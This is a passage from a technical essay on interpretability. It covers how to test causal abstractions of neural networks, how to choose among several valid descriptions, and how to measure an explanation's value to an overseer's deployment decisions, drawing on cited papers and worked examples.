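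In the top-down version, the tester sets one or more high-level variables to random values and picks a random low-level state that corresponds to those values. In the bottom-up version, the tester starts from a low-level intervention and translates it into a high-level one. In both, the tester sometimes also overwrites the omitted variables with random values. These variables should have no effect if the description is right, so ω translates overwriting them as no intervention, and any resulting change in the abstracted output counts as error.

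About 30 interventions were enough to detect most of the defects. One description tested on the compiled transformer was wrong only when the first item in a list was the smallest. A 95% chance of detecting this error required about 2.5 times as many trials as there were items in the list, so the number of trials depended on how rare the error was and not on the size of the transformer. By the same reasoning, a description that fails on one intervention in a million requires about three million random trials for a 95% chance of detection.

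Méloux and colleagues also prove that if a detailed description summarises a network and a coarser one summarises the detailed description, the coarse description's error relative to the network is at most the sum of the errors of the two steps. This holds for one particular distance *D*, and only if the interventions sampled at each level correspond. Under those conditions, an overseer who reads only the coarse description can bound its error without testing it separately against the network.

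### What simulated systems leave untested

Most of the ten systems have no omitted variables, so the full CAE and the reduced version are the same test there, and the results can't show whether testing omitted variables helps. One appendix lists the adder and the gene network as the exceptions, but according to another, the adder has no omitted variables either. The evidence for the extra test comes mainly from the two small experiments that the researchers designed to make it necessary. The reasoning behind the test is still sound, because nobody can detect a variable's influence without changing that variable.

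Someone also has to decide what counts as omitted. The benchmark exempts "internal" variables, which carry an effect from one described variable to the next. The second layer of the thirteen-variable network would be internal, since overwriting it changes the answer only because it connects the two equalities to the output. The exemption is reasonable, but a careless tester could use it to excuse a description that leaves out a variable it should include.

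Random values may also disrupt a trained network too much. The boundary variables in Alpaca left most of a layer unused, and filling the unused part with noise would probably ruin the output even if the description were right. Copying in values from other runs is less disruptive, but it reveals a hidden dependence only if some of those runs contain whatever triggers it.

All ten systems give each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables, but trained networks often don't. The only neural network in the benchmark was compiled, not trained. The CAE scores whatever abstraction map the tester supplies, and the researchers acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could pass, so their measure doesn't resolve the dilemma about non-linear maps.

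### Matching the claim to the evidence

A score that supports one claim may not support a stronger one. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts interpretability questions and methods by their place on computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal ladder, and includes a pilot study of whether the wording of claims matches the strength of their evidence. The ladder separates what occurs together in observations, what happens after an intervention, and what would have happened in a particular case if something had been different. For a neural network, even the last kind of question can be tested directly by running the same input again with a single change.

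The results in this section suggest the following limits on what each kind of evidence supports.

| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A probe reads the variable from the activations | The information is there | Whether the network uses it |
| Swaps produce the predicted answers | Changing this location affects the answer as described, on inputs like those tested | Whether the map does part of the work, and whether inner values are right |
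| Setting inner variables to chosen values produces the predicted results | The rules between the described variables are right for those values | Whether omitted variables matter |
| Overwriting omitted variables changes nothing | Those variables don't matter at the values tried | Rare values and combinations |
| The results hold on new kinds of input | The description extends to those inputs | Inputs of other kinds, and the network after retraining |

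### Checks for a proposed abstraction

These checks run roughly from cheap to expensive. A failure at one step usually makes the later ones pointless until someone revises the description.

1. Before searching, write down the high-level model, the inputs and interventions it covers, and which variables it treats as omitted and which as internal. This stops anyone from redrawing the boundaries after a failure.
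2. Try the simplest map first: single units, then a rotation, then anything non-linear. Report the score for each. If only a non-linear map works, check whether it repeats a computation that the network is supposed to perform.
3. Compare the score with that of a trivial guess, and with the score of the same search on an untrained network. If the untrained network does as well, the result is no evidence about what training produced.
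4. Test on inputs with new contents, such as new names or a wider range of numbers, and not just on new combinations of old ones.
5. Set the inner variables to chosen values, several at a time, and compare all the described variables that follow, not only the final answer.
6. Overwrite the omitted variables, first with values from other runs and then, if the network tolerates it, with random ones.
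7. Put rival models and rival locations through the same tests. Where two rivals both pass but contradict each other, search for an input that separates them.
8. State how many trials the description survived and what failure rate they rule out. With no failures in 300 random trials, one can exclude failure rates above about 1% with 95% confidence, but only for inputs and interventions drawn in the same way.

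## Which of several valid abstractions is better?

Tests of validity rule out false descriptions, but several true ones can remain. On inputs of 0 and 1, the model with [a=b] and [c=d] exactly describes the thirteen-variable network that solves the hierarchical equality task. It stays exact if we drop [c=d] and compute the answer from [a=b], c and d. It also stays exact if we drop [a=b] instead, or drop both and keep only the input-output rule, which gives four valid descriptions. A model with twenty inner variables that could be dropped in the same way would have more than a million valid versions.

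The four descriptions never contradict each other, so no experiment on the network can show that one is right and the others wrong. Choosing among them requires a criterion for what makes one true description better than another, and researchers have proposed several.

### Consistency against information loss

One might simply pick the description with the smallest error, measured as the mismatch between intervening first and abstracting first. Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas (2022), in *Towards Computing an Optimal Abstraction for Structural Causal Models*, explain why this fails. A search for the smallest error can merge all variables into one and all values of that variable into a single value. The two routes then always agree, so the error is zero, and the model contains no information at all. They propose minimising

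$$e(\alpha)+\lambda\, i(\alpha)$$

instead, where α is the abstraction, *e* its error, *i* the information it loses, and λ the weight given to that loss.

To measure the loss, they convert the high-level model's probabilities back into probabilities for the low-level states. The high-level model doesn't distinguish between merged states, so the conversion splits their combined probability equally among them. The loss is the distance between the result and the true low-level probabilities. In their example, they reduce a model of environmental stress, smoking and cancer to one of smoking and cancer. The error is zero, but the loss is about 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 0.83.

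On the first hidden layer of the small network, with all sixteen inputs equally likely, the loss is 0.36 for the description with both equalities, 0.41 with one and 0.45 with neither. The error is zero in each case, so the description with both equalities scores best of the three for any positive λ. The full list of activations scores even better, because it has no error and no loss. The formula has no penalty for length, so someone has to limit the description's size before the search begins.

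There is also more than one way to measure error and loss. *Quantifying Consistency and Information Loss for Causal Abstraction Learning* (Zennaro, Turrini and Damoulas, 2023) defines a family of measures with five adjustable parts: the distance, the method of converting back, the routes to compare, the way of combining errors, and the list of interventions to check. Its simulations show that two of the measures can select different abstractions of the same system.

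In the simulation, one laboratory has a detailed model of smoking and lung cancer, and another wants a simple model that links smoking to a health index. If the index determines who gets further examinations, the two models should classify the same share of patients, which the consistency measure tests. If the first laboratory wants to feed the simple model's output into its own model to predict car accidents, it needs the measure of information loss.

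| Result for smokers | Abstraction with the best consistency | Abstraction with the least information loss |
|---|---|---|
| Share in the top health class: detailed model, simple model | 80%, 80% | 68%, 80% |
| Predicted chance of an accident (77% in the detailed model) | 34% | 68% |

Each abstraction does well on the task its measure was meant for and badly on the other. The list of interventions also mattered. When used to predict lung cancer after a change in the environment, an abstraction selected on a short list of relevant interventions had errors of 12 to 18 percentage points. One selected on a longer list had errors of 22 to 28 points, because the selection also took irrelevant interventions into account. An overseer can therefore choose a worse description if she tests candidates on every possible intervention instead of just the ones she might make.

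### The causal information bottleneck

The information bottleneck is an older statistical method that compresses a variable while keeping what it reveals about a chosen target. Simoes, Dastani and van Ommen (2024), in *The Causal Information Bottleneck and Optimal Causal Variable Abstractions*, adapt it to keep control over the target instead. For a detailed variable *X*, a summary variable *T* computed from it, and a target *Y*, they minimise

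$$I(X;T)-\beta\, I_c(Y\mid do(T)).$$

The first term is the number of bits that *T* retains about *X*, so a shorter summary has a lower score. $I_c$ is the average number of bits of uncertainty about *Y* that setting *T* removes, and β is the value placed on each of those bits.

One test case concerns four possible mutations in mice, with body mass as the target. A mutation at just one of the first two positions adds 1 to body mass. Mutations at both add 4, or 3 if the third position is mutated too. The fourth position has no effect. The sixteen mutation patterns therefore fall into four groups, with effects of 0, 1, 3 and 4. A summary that records only the group keeps all the control that mutations give over body mass.

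Wild and laboratory strains of mice differ in both mutations and body mass, so some mutations correlate with mass without affecting it. The ordinary information bottleneck fails to find the right groups here. The causal version found them in 95% of runs when set to value only control. It requires either the effects of interventions or enough data to estimate them. This is rarely a problem with a neural network, because anyone with the weights can intervene directly.

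The method returns different variables for different targets. The table shows the scores of four summaries of the small network's inputs for each of three targets, with all sixteen inputs equally likely and β = 2. Lower scores are better.

| Target | No summary | [a=b] | Whether the two comparisons agree | Both equalities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer | 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| The result of comparing a with b | 0 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
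| The results of both comparisons | 0 | −1 | −1 | −2 |

If the target is the answer, the best summary is whether the comparisons agree. That is the same as the answer, so it reveals nothing about how the network gets there. If an engineer needs to know which comparison went wrong, the target is the results of both, and the method keeps both equalities. With β below 1, no summary is informative enough to justify its length, whatever the target.

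Setting *T* also requires a rule for choosing among the many detailed states that share one value of *T*. Simoes and colleagues weight these states equally in practice, but note that this is a choice. This choice explains why [a=b] scores so badly in the top row. When c equals d in half of the cases, setting [a=b] leaves the answer as uncertain as before. If c equalled d in 90% of cases, in both the inputs and the weights, setting [a=b] would remove 0.53 bits of uncertainty about the answer.

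### Description length

Another approach is to choose the description that takes the fewest symbols. Its most general form uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. Lemeire and Buijsman (2025), in *Defining and Evaluating the Degrees of Abstraction in Explanations with Kolmogorov Complexity*, apply this measure to a stock example from philosophy, in which a pigeon that pecks at anything red pecks at a scarlet card. Most people find "because the card was red" a better explanation than "because it was scarlet", which is too narrow, or "because it was something stimulating", which is too broad.

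Lemeire and Buijsman propose that a good variable picks out a set that can't be split without extra description. "Red or yellow" fails, because describing red things and then yellow things takes no longer than describing the combined set. "Brightly coloured" passes, because a single measure of brightness defines it, and splitting the set would require another rule for where to divide it. The best explanation of a case uses the largest unsplittable set that contains the case and whose members all produce the same response.

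This gives the expected answer about the pigeon, but whether a variable can be split depends on what we can measure. "Something stimulating" splits into red things, food and tickling if we look only at the stimuli. If a researcher finds one brain signal that all of them trigger, "something stimulating" becomes a good variable. The neural network equivalent would be a category of inputs that looks arbitrary to a person but shares one representation in the activations.

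No algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general, and its value depends on the programming language. Changing the language changes its value by at most a fixed constant, which hardly matters for very long data, but the constant can be larger than an explanation short enough to read.

In the small network, which description is shortest depends on the language. Suppose the objects are whole numbers from 0 to 9, for which all four descriptions are still exact. In a language that can only list the result for each combination of inputs, at one bit per result, the input-output rule takes 10,000 bits. The description with one equality takes 300 bits, and the description with both takes 204 (100 for each comparison and 4 for combining them). In a language with an instruction for equality, all four descriptions use the same three tests, so naming the inner variables doesn't shorten the description.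 If the language has an instruction for "contains an even number of ones", the shortest description on zeros and ones is the even-number reading, which fails when a third kind of object appears.

Simplicity can itself be measured in several ways. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish the number of things an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it, and the length of the shortest program that generates it, and they warn that these measures can rank explanations differently. Their example is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), whose sparsity penalty counts things mentioned. An SAE with a dictionary of a million features may need only a few for each input, but identifying each one takes about 20 bits, compared with 10 for a dictionary of a thousand. They report that counting bits instead of features avoided unwanted feature splitting and gave a principled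 way to choose the dictionary size. That size is best for a particular way of encoding features, so it doesn't show that the network itself has a correct level of abstraction.

### Effective information

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel's theory of causal emergence makes a bolder claim, that a coarse description can capture more causation than the detailed one it summarises. Its measure, effective information, is the number of bits that setting a system's state reveals about what happens next, when each of the *n* possible states is set equally often:

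$$\mathrm{EI}=H\!\left(\frac1n\sum_{s}P(\text{next}\mid do(s))\right)-\frac1n\sum_{s}H\big(P(\text{next}\mid do(s))\big).$$

*H* is entropy, the uncertainty of a probability distribution, measured in bits. The first term is large when different settings lead to different results, and the second is small when each setting has a predictable result. Effective information is therefore higher for descriptions whose states have distinct and reliable effects.

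Take a system with four states, in which states 1, 2 and 3 lead to state 1, and state 4 leads to itself. Every result is certain, so the second term is zero. Setting each state equally often produces state 1 three quarters of the time and state 4 one quarter of the time, so

$$\mathrm{EI}=-\tfrac34\log_2\tfrac34-\tfrac14\log_2\tfrac14\approx 0.81\text{ bits}.$$

Merging states 1, 2 and 3 into one gives a system with two states, each of which leads to itself. If we set each state equally often, each result occurs half the time, and the effective information rises to 1 bit. By this measure, the two-state description is better than the four-state one.

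The mechanism is the same in both systems, but state 4 was set a quarter of the time in the detailed system and half the time in the merged one. The advantage disappears when the frequency is held constant.

| How often state 4 is set | Four states | After merging |
|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 0.47 bits | 0.47 bits |
| 1/4 | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 1/2 | 1 bit | 1 bit |

If the detailed states keep the same weights at both levels, merging them never increases the number of bits.

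Setting states equally often is meant to measure the mechanism itself, independently of which states are common in use. But "equally often" requires a list of states, and choosing a level means choosing that list, so using equal weights at each level changes the experiment along with the description. One could instead use whichever weights give the highest figure at each level, but then both levels in the example score 1 bit and the measure does not distinguish between them.

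The small network behaves the same way. When each object from 0 to 9 appears equally often, the inputs give 0.68 bits about the answer, because most pairs differ and the answer is True 82% of the time. If the description includes one or both equalities, and every variable that feeds the answer takes each of its values equally often, the figure is 1 bit. If the equalities are true only as often as those inputs would make them, the figure is 0.68 bits again. The extra 0.32 bits don't help an overseer who will see ordinary inputs.

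### When merged states have different effects

In the four-state example, merging the three states was harmless because they had the same effect. Many useful summaries, such as total cholesterol, merge states that have different effects. Xia and Bareinboim (2025), in *Causal Abstraction Inference under Lossy Representations*, point out that most definitions of causal abstraction don't apply to such summaries, even though people often create them when reducing data to fewer dimensions.

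The main example has two insurance companies and three plans. Plans 1 and 2 are cheap, and plan 3 is expensive. A claim has a 90% chance of approval under plans 1 and 3, but only 10% under plan 2. An analyst merges the two cheap plans into one category and asks how likely approval is if a customer is given a cheap plan. The question has no single answer because the chance of approval depends on which cheap plan the customer gets.

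Xia and Bareinboim treat the merged category as a random draw from the states it contains. Plan 1 makes up 80% of the cheap plans that the first company sells, so the chance of approval is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The second company has the opposite mix, which gives 0.26. Xia and Bareinboim prove that this method can turn any detailed model of the kind they study into a smaller one that gives consistent answers to every high-level question, provided each high-level intervention is interpreted as the corresponding random draw.

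The smaller model also needs an arrow from company to approval. The detailed model doesn't have one because there the company affects approval only through the plan. Once the plans are merged into price categories, the company still matters even when the category is known, because it helps indicate which plan in the category it is. Someone who kept the original arrows would wrongly conclude that which company sells a cheap plan doesn't matter for approval.

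The guarantee covers the lottery as a whole, not each state in it. A customer who is given plan 2 has a 10% chance of approval, whichever company sold it. The weights can also go out of date. If the first company stopped selling plan 1, the company's figure would fall from 0.74 to 0.10, even though every plan worked as before. Xia and Bareinboim say that other weights are possible. They weight each plan by its frequency given the company, which is sensible when the future resembles the data.

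A careless summary of the small network can go wrong in the same way. Suppose an overseer is told only whether at least one pair matches. The network answers True if both pairs match and False if only one does. When the inputs are 0 and 1 equally often, it answers True in a third of the cases with at least one match. If each pair instead matches 90% of the time, independently of the other, that share is 82%. The overseer might think the network had changed when only its inputs had. A lossy description is safer if it also reports how much weight each case received in its averages and the range of effects within each category.

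### Explanatory virtues

Philosophers of science have long asked how to choose between theories that fit the same evidence. Ayonrinde and Jaburi collect their answers into a list for interpretability research. They did this because two research groups studying the same task had published explanations that both seemed valid but contradicted each other.

Their list combines four traditions. From the Bayesian one they take accuracy, the probability that explanation *E* gives to the observed data, and precision, which rewards an explanation for ruling things out. They also measure how well an explanation ties observations $x_1,\dots,x_n$ together:

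$$\log\frac{P(x_1,\dots,x_n\mid E)}{\prod_i P(x_i\mid E)}.$$

This is zero if the explanation treats the observations as unrelated, and positive if it makes them more probable together than they would be separately. From Thomas Kuhn they take consistency, simplicity and fruitfulness, which is success on data that played no part in forming the explanation. From Karl Popper and David Deutsch they take the requirements that an explanation be testable and hard to vary. An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit improves

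$$\log P(\text{data}\mid E)-k(E),$$

where *k* is a measure of its complexity. The last tradition values explanations that appeal to general laws.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between valid explanations. By these standards, the full record of a network's arithmetic is a poor explanation, though perfectly accurate, because it is long and its details are easy to vary. In the small network, changing the coefficient 0.99 to 0.98 doesn't change any answer on inputs of zeros and ones. Unless the data include interventions, the model with two equalities is also easy to vary into its rival with [a=c] and [b=d].

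They also use the list to judge four methods of explanation.

| Method | Strengths | Weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping similar inputs or activations | Testable; as simple as the number of groups allows | Gives no causal steps; unusual inputs may fit no group |
| Sparse autoencoders | Accurate; one dictionary serves many inputs | Easy to adjust after the fact, for example by adding features |
| Circuits, tested by causal abstraction | Causal, testable and faithful under interventions | Usually treat each task separately; few general laws |
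| Compact proofs | Reward accuracy and simplicity together | Nobody yet knows how to scale them to much larger models |

A compact proof uses an explanation of a network to guarantee that its accuracy is at least some figure. The explanation is better if that figure is higher or the proof takes less computation. For the small network with objects from 0 to 9, a proof without any explanation has to run the network on all 10,000 inputs. A proof that first establishes by algebra that the later layers depend only on the distances |a − b| and |c − d| has to check only 100 combinations. Both proofs guarantee 100% accuracy, so the reduction from 10,000 checks to 100 measures what the explanation contributed. Ayonrinde and Jaburi find this method the most promising of the four, although their ratings are judgements against a rubric, not measurements.

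Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend the virtues as signs that an explanation is likely to be true, which helps when two explanations conflict. Fruitfulness, for example, counts against the even-number reading of the small network. But the four descriptions that include both equalities, one or neither are all true, so evidence of truth can't help a user choose between them. The virtues are then only a list of things a user might want. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that researchers with different goals can weight the virtues differently, and they say that choosing an explanation involves values.

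### One network under every criterion

Applied to the small network, the criteria don't agree on a level, and each depends on something that the network doesn't supply.

| Criterion | Preferred description | What someone has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Error alone | None; all four have zero error | The interventions to check and the measure of distance |
| Error plus information loss | Both equalities | λ, how to share probability among merged states, and a limit on size |
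| Causal information bottleneck, β = 2 | The input-output rule if the target is the answer; both equalities if it is the two comparisons | The target, β, and the weights on interventions |
| Description length, objects 0 to 9, rules written as lists | Both equalities | The language |
| Effective information, objects 0 to 9 | Any description with at least one equality | How often to set each state |
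| Explanatory virtues | Depends on the user | The measure of simplicity and the weight of each virtue |

Both equalities do well in several rows, but this is only weak support. More detailed abstractions would do even better on information loss if size were unlimited, and the description-length results depend on using a language that cannot express "equal".

Some of these choices are easier to defend than others. The weights on states can be based on the inputs the network will receive in use, and the list of interventions on what the overseer is able to do. Nobody has an intuition about whether β should be 2 or 5, but one can often set a limit instead of choosing β directly. Simoes and colleagues derive their formula from the problem of finding the shortest summary that keeps a required amount of control. One can also limit the summary to a length the overseer has time to read and look for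 the one that keeps the most control.

An explanation's target has no default, because the network's weights don't determine whether the outcome that matters is the network's answer, the result of one comparison, or its behaviour on new objects. That depends on what the overseer stands to gain or lose from each of her possible decisions.

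## How is an explanation's value to an overseer measured?

If we know which decisions an overseer can make and what she could gain or lose from each, we can measure an explanation's value by how much it improves her decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) give formulas for this in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, based on mathematics that statisticians developed in the 1950s to compare experiments.

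### The value of information

A decision problem has four parts: the actions the overseer can take, the facts she is unsure of, the payoff *u(a, s)* of each action *a* in each possible state *s* of those facts, and the probability of each state given what she sees. Anything she sees before deciding, such as a test result or an explanation, is called a signal.

Without a signal, the best she can do is pick the action with the highest average payoff. With a signal *V*, she can pick a different action for each value *v* of the signal:

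$$R_\varnothing=\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)],\qquad R_V=\mathbb{E}_v\Big[\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,s)\mid V=v]\Big].$$

The difference $R_V-R_\varnothing$ is the value of information. Both formulas assume an ideal reasoner, who knows all the probabilities and always takes the best action. Nobody who sees only *V* can do better than $R_V$ on average.

Suppose a supplier offers an overseer a network that solves the hierarchical equality task on all sixteen inputs of 0 and 1. She knows that it either compares a with b and c with d, which is sound, or compares a with c and b with d, which will fail on new kinds of object. Its inputs in use will include such objects, but she can't test it on them before she decides whether to deploy it. She thinks there is a 70% chance that it is sound. She gains 10 if she deploys a sound network, loses 40 if she deploys a faulty one, and gains nothing if she rejects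 the network.

Without more information, deploying the network is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 40 = −5 on average, so the overseer rejects it and gets 0. If an explanation reveals which pairs the network compares, she deploys it only when it is sound, which is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average. The value of the explanation is the difference, 7 − 0 = 7.

Explanations can also be wrong. If this one names the right pairs 90% of the time, deploying whenever it indicates a sound network has an expected value of 0.63 × 10 − 0.03 × 40 = 5.1. If it is right only 60% of the time, the same policy is worth 0.42 × 10 − 0.12 × 40 = −0.6, so she should reject the network whatever the explanation indicates. The explanation then has no value to her, although it still carries some information about the network.

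| Cost of deploying a faulty network | Best payoff without an explanation | Value if always right | Value if right 90% of the time | Value if right 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0 | 7 | 5.1 | 0 |
| 10 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |

In the bottom row, the loss from a fault is so small that the overseer should deploy the network even after a 90% reliable warning. The same explanation is worth 5.1 to an overseer who would lose 40 from a fault. Guo and colleagues show that an overseer who can't state her payoffs exactly can still compare explanations across many possible payoffs.

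### Three measures

Guo and colleagues define three quantities, which they recommend estimating in order.

The theoretic value is the most that any user could gain, $R_X-R_\varnothing$, where *X* is all the information about the case. It depends only on the decision problem, not on the explanation. If it is small compared with $R_\varnothing$, there is little reason to expect any explanation to help. In the example above, it is 7 if *X* includes the network's activations. An ideal reasoner given only the explanation *Z* would gain $R_Z-R_\varnothing$ of this value.

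The human-complementary value is the part of that gain that people's own judgment misses. Researchers record the decisions $A^H$ that people make without the explanation, treat them as a signal for an ideal reasoner, and calculate $R_X-R_{A^H}$. Suppose trained reviewers study the activations and approve 90% of sound networks and 20% of faulty ones. Following their decisions is worth 0.63 × 10 − 0.06 × 40 = 3.9, so an explanation could add at most 3.1.

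The behavioural value is the measured effect of showing people the explanation. Researchers randomly assign people to see it or not, then compare the average payoffs. If reviewers with the explanation approve 95% of sound networks and 10% of faulty ones, their average payoff is 5.45, which is 1.55 more than without it. This gain is only 22% of the theoretic value, but it is half of the payoff that reviewers were missing without the explanation.

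The behavioural value can be negative, because an explanation can mislead people. It can also exceed the theoretic value if people without the explanation do worse than they would by ignoring the case and relying only on the odds. Guo and colleagues treat this as a sign of a badly designed task, because telling people the odds might have helped as much as the explanation did.

The ideal reasoner's payoff is difficult to estimate when the information consists of images or text. Every radiograph in a dataset is unique, so a naive calculation would match each one to its outcome and make the ideal reasoner's decisions look perfect. Guo and colleagues therefore group similar cases and check the result on held-out data. Grouping discards detail, so people who see the original images could in principle exceed the estimated payoff.

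### Why an ideal reasoner doesn't need the explanation

Many explanations of AI predictions, such as a heat map of the words that mattered most, are functions of the input and the prediction $\hat{Y}$. Guo and colleagues prove that such an explanation adds nothing for an ideal reasoner who has both:

$$R_{X\cup\hat{Y}\cup Z}=R_{X\cup\hat{Y}}.$$

The proof uses a theorem by the statistician David Blackwell. One signal is a garbling of another if someone could produce it from the other alone, perhaps with added noise. Blackwell showed that a garbling never supports better decisions than the original, whatever the payoffs. Someone with the input and the prediction can compute the explanation, so adding it gives them only a garbling of what they already had. Dropping the explanation is also a garbling, so the input and prediction have the same value with or without it. An ideal reasoner who has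 everything the network received doesn't need the prediction either.

The result requires that the explanation depend only on the input and the prediction. That holds for a fixed network, but an overseer is often unsure what kind of network she has. In the deployment example, both candidate networks give the same sixteen answers, so the explanation is worth 7 even to an ideal reasoner who has seen every input and answer. It becomes redundant only when the reasoner also has the activations and could work out the pairs from them.

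| What the overseer receives | Value to an ideal reasoner | Value to someone who can't interpret activations |
|---|---|---|
| The answers on the sixteen inputs | 0 | 0 |
| Which pairs the network compares | 7 | 7 |
| All activations on the sixteen inputs | 7 | 0 |

An ideal reasoner is never worse off with more detail, so a calculation that assumes one can't rank a coarse level above a finer level that includes all its information. The calculation can still rule out levels that are too coarse, such as the list of answers here. Choosing among the remaining levels requires knowing the overseer's limits.

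Guo and colleagues describe three kinds of limited reasoner. A misinformed reasoner sees only a blurred version of the input, and gains if the explanation is easier to use than the input. A misoptimising reasoner has the right beliefs but doesn't reliably choose the best action. An explanation can help this reasoner judge whether the AI's prediction is correct and so decide when to follow it. An uninformed reasoner doesn't know how the inputs or predictions relate to the facts, and gains only if the explanation states something about the facts directly, such as the probability that the prediction is right.

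Overseers with these different limits need explanations at different levels of abstraction. A busy engineer who understands the equality task can use "the network compares a with c". An official who doesn't know why that comparison matters needs "the network will probably fail on new kinds of object", which is less detailed but more relevant to her decision.

According to *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems*, an explanation's benefit depends largely on whether users can verify the AI's output. Guo and colleagues disagree. A general statement that a model is often wrong doesn't let anyone check a particular answer, but it may lead people to make better use of their own knowledge.

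### The measures applied

The medical example uses hospital records and chest radiographs. A physician decides whether to order a biopsy for a patient who may have a heart condition. The researchers infer from blood tests whether the condition is present. Ordering a biopsy scores 1 if the condition is present and 0 if it is absent, while not ordering one scores 0.5 either way. The theoretic value is about 0.12, or roughly 25% of the baseline, so using the available information better could noticeably improve decisions.

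The researchers then compared four explanations of an AI model's prediction. Two scored the parts of the input by their contribution to the prediction. The other two each showed a similar patient, one with the same prediction and one with a different prediction. The similar patients were worth more to an ideal reasoner than the scores, but each explanation alone was worth far less than 0.12. A physician would have to extract more from the radiograph itself to approach the full gain.

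The human-complementary value was also about 0.12, which implies that the human decisions captured almost none of the gain on their own. But a rule-based program generated those decisions from radiology reports, so the figure isn't evidence of how physicians decide.

Guo and colleagues also reanalysed two earlier experiments with real participants. In one, people had to spot fake hotel reviews. Highlighting important words raised accuracy by 10 percentage points, and showing similar reviews raised it by 8. Highlighting random words raised it by 7, so the explanations' content may not have been the source of much of the benefit. In the other, people judged whether product reviews were positive, and four types of explanation changed accuracy by between −2 and +1 points. The explanations contained almost no information that people had missed in their own judgments. Guo and colleagues say that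 their method would have predicted this failure before anyone ran the experiment.

Their interpretability demonstration is a simplified audit. They trained two language models, one on toxic comments and one on non-toxic comments, and picked one at random for each test prompt. The overseer sees the prompt, the generated text and descriptions of one to five features from a sparse autoencoder, and must decide whether the model was trained on toxic comments. The overseer scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The language model Qwen3-14B wrote the feature descriptions and acted as the overseer.

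| Features shown | Change in the overseer's accuracy, percentage points | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | −1 to 1 |
| 2 | 0 | −1 to 7 |
| 3 | 2 | 1 to 3 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 to 4 |
| 5 | 4 | 3 to 5 |

For an ideal reasoner, the value stopped rising at three features, which alone provided about 96% of the possible gain. Qwen3-14B kept improving up to five features, but even then it fell well short of the ideal reasoner. An explanation whose length was based on the ideal reasoner's results would therefore have been too short for Qwen3-14B. The experiment measured the features' value to only one language model, and people might need more or fewer features.

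### Common substitutes

Measuring decisions takes time and requires cases with known answers, so researchers often measure something easier.

One substitute is a faithfulness score, but Guo and colleagues call faithfulness neither necessary nor sufficient for improving people's understanding. A full list of the network's activations is perfectly faithful but useless to an overseer who can't interpret it. An unfaithful explanation can help if its content happens to correlate with the facts that matter. For example, a heat map can help someone spot fake reviews by highlighting words typical of them, even if the network never used those words. Faithfulness still matters because this help may disappear when the inputs or the network change.

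An explanation can raise users' ratings without improving their decisions. In an experiment from *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0% of questions correctly on their own, 49.8% after seeing an AI's answer, and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. They were more confident after seeing the explanation, but no more accurate. They knew the AI had been right about 76% of the time in the past, so they would probably have done better by simply accepting its answers.

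Explanations can also make people rely more on an AI when it is wrong. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports that people who saw only an AI's predictions relied more on the correct ones than on the wrong ones. Explanations written by a language model increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on correct ones, and didn't improve average accuracy. A drop in trust can be a good result. In the medical studies covered by *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, some explanations lowered clinicians' trust when the AI's advice was incorrect.

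A third substitute is whether users can predict the network's outputs. This is itself a decision problem, in which the unknown fact is the output and a correct guess earns a point. It is a good measure for an overseer whose decision depends on those same outputs. But in the deployment example, the overseer can predict all sixteen answers without knowing whether the network is sound. Asking her to predict the answer on (0, 1, 2, 2) would be a much better test, because the two candidates disagree there.

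### Do explanations improve decisions on average?

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments in 74 papers. One experiment could contribute several results, so Guo and colleagues' description of them as 370 studies is inaccurate. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together.

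People working with AI did better than people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI provided an explanation made no statistically significant difference to either comparison.

This is evidence against a general benefit, but it doesn't show that explanations never help. The analysis compares results across different tasks and designs, so a benefit in some settings could cancel harm in others. In a review of medical studies, for example, explanations improved performance in five of the 13 studies that measured it, made no difference in six and worsened it in two. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals’ comprehension*, a study of people reading radiology reports, found cases in which the AI's explanation of a wrong answer led a reader who was also wrong to the right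 one.

Feedback may explain part of the variation. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined the same 74 papers and recorded whether participants were given the correct answer after each case. Only ten papers included conditions with this feedback. For conditions with explanations, the table compares people working with AI against whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

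| Condition | Results | Difference, standard deviations | 95% credible interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation and feedback | 24 | +0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |
| Explanation without feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |

Berger and colleagues suggest that explanations help mainly when people can learn from feedback how reliable the AI is. None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so Berger and colleagues call for experiments that do. If they are right, explanations may help many overseers little, because an overseer who rejects a network never finds out how it would have performed, and one who approves a network may wait years to see a rare failure.

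The meta-analysis also provides little evidence about which level of abstraction suits an overseer. Most of its participants were judging a single case with an AI's suggestion in front of them, and its experiments date from 2020 to 2023. An overseer instead decides whether to deploy, repair or stop a network, and explanations could be worth more or less for that decision.

### When the overseer is a program

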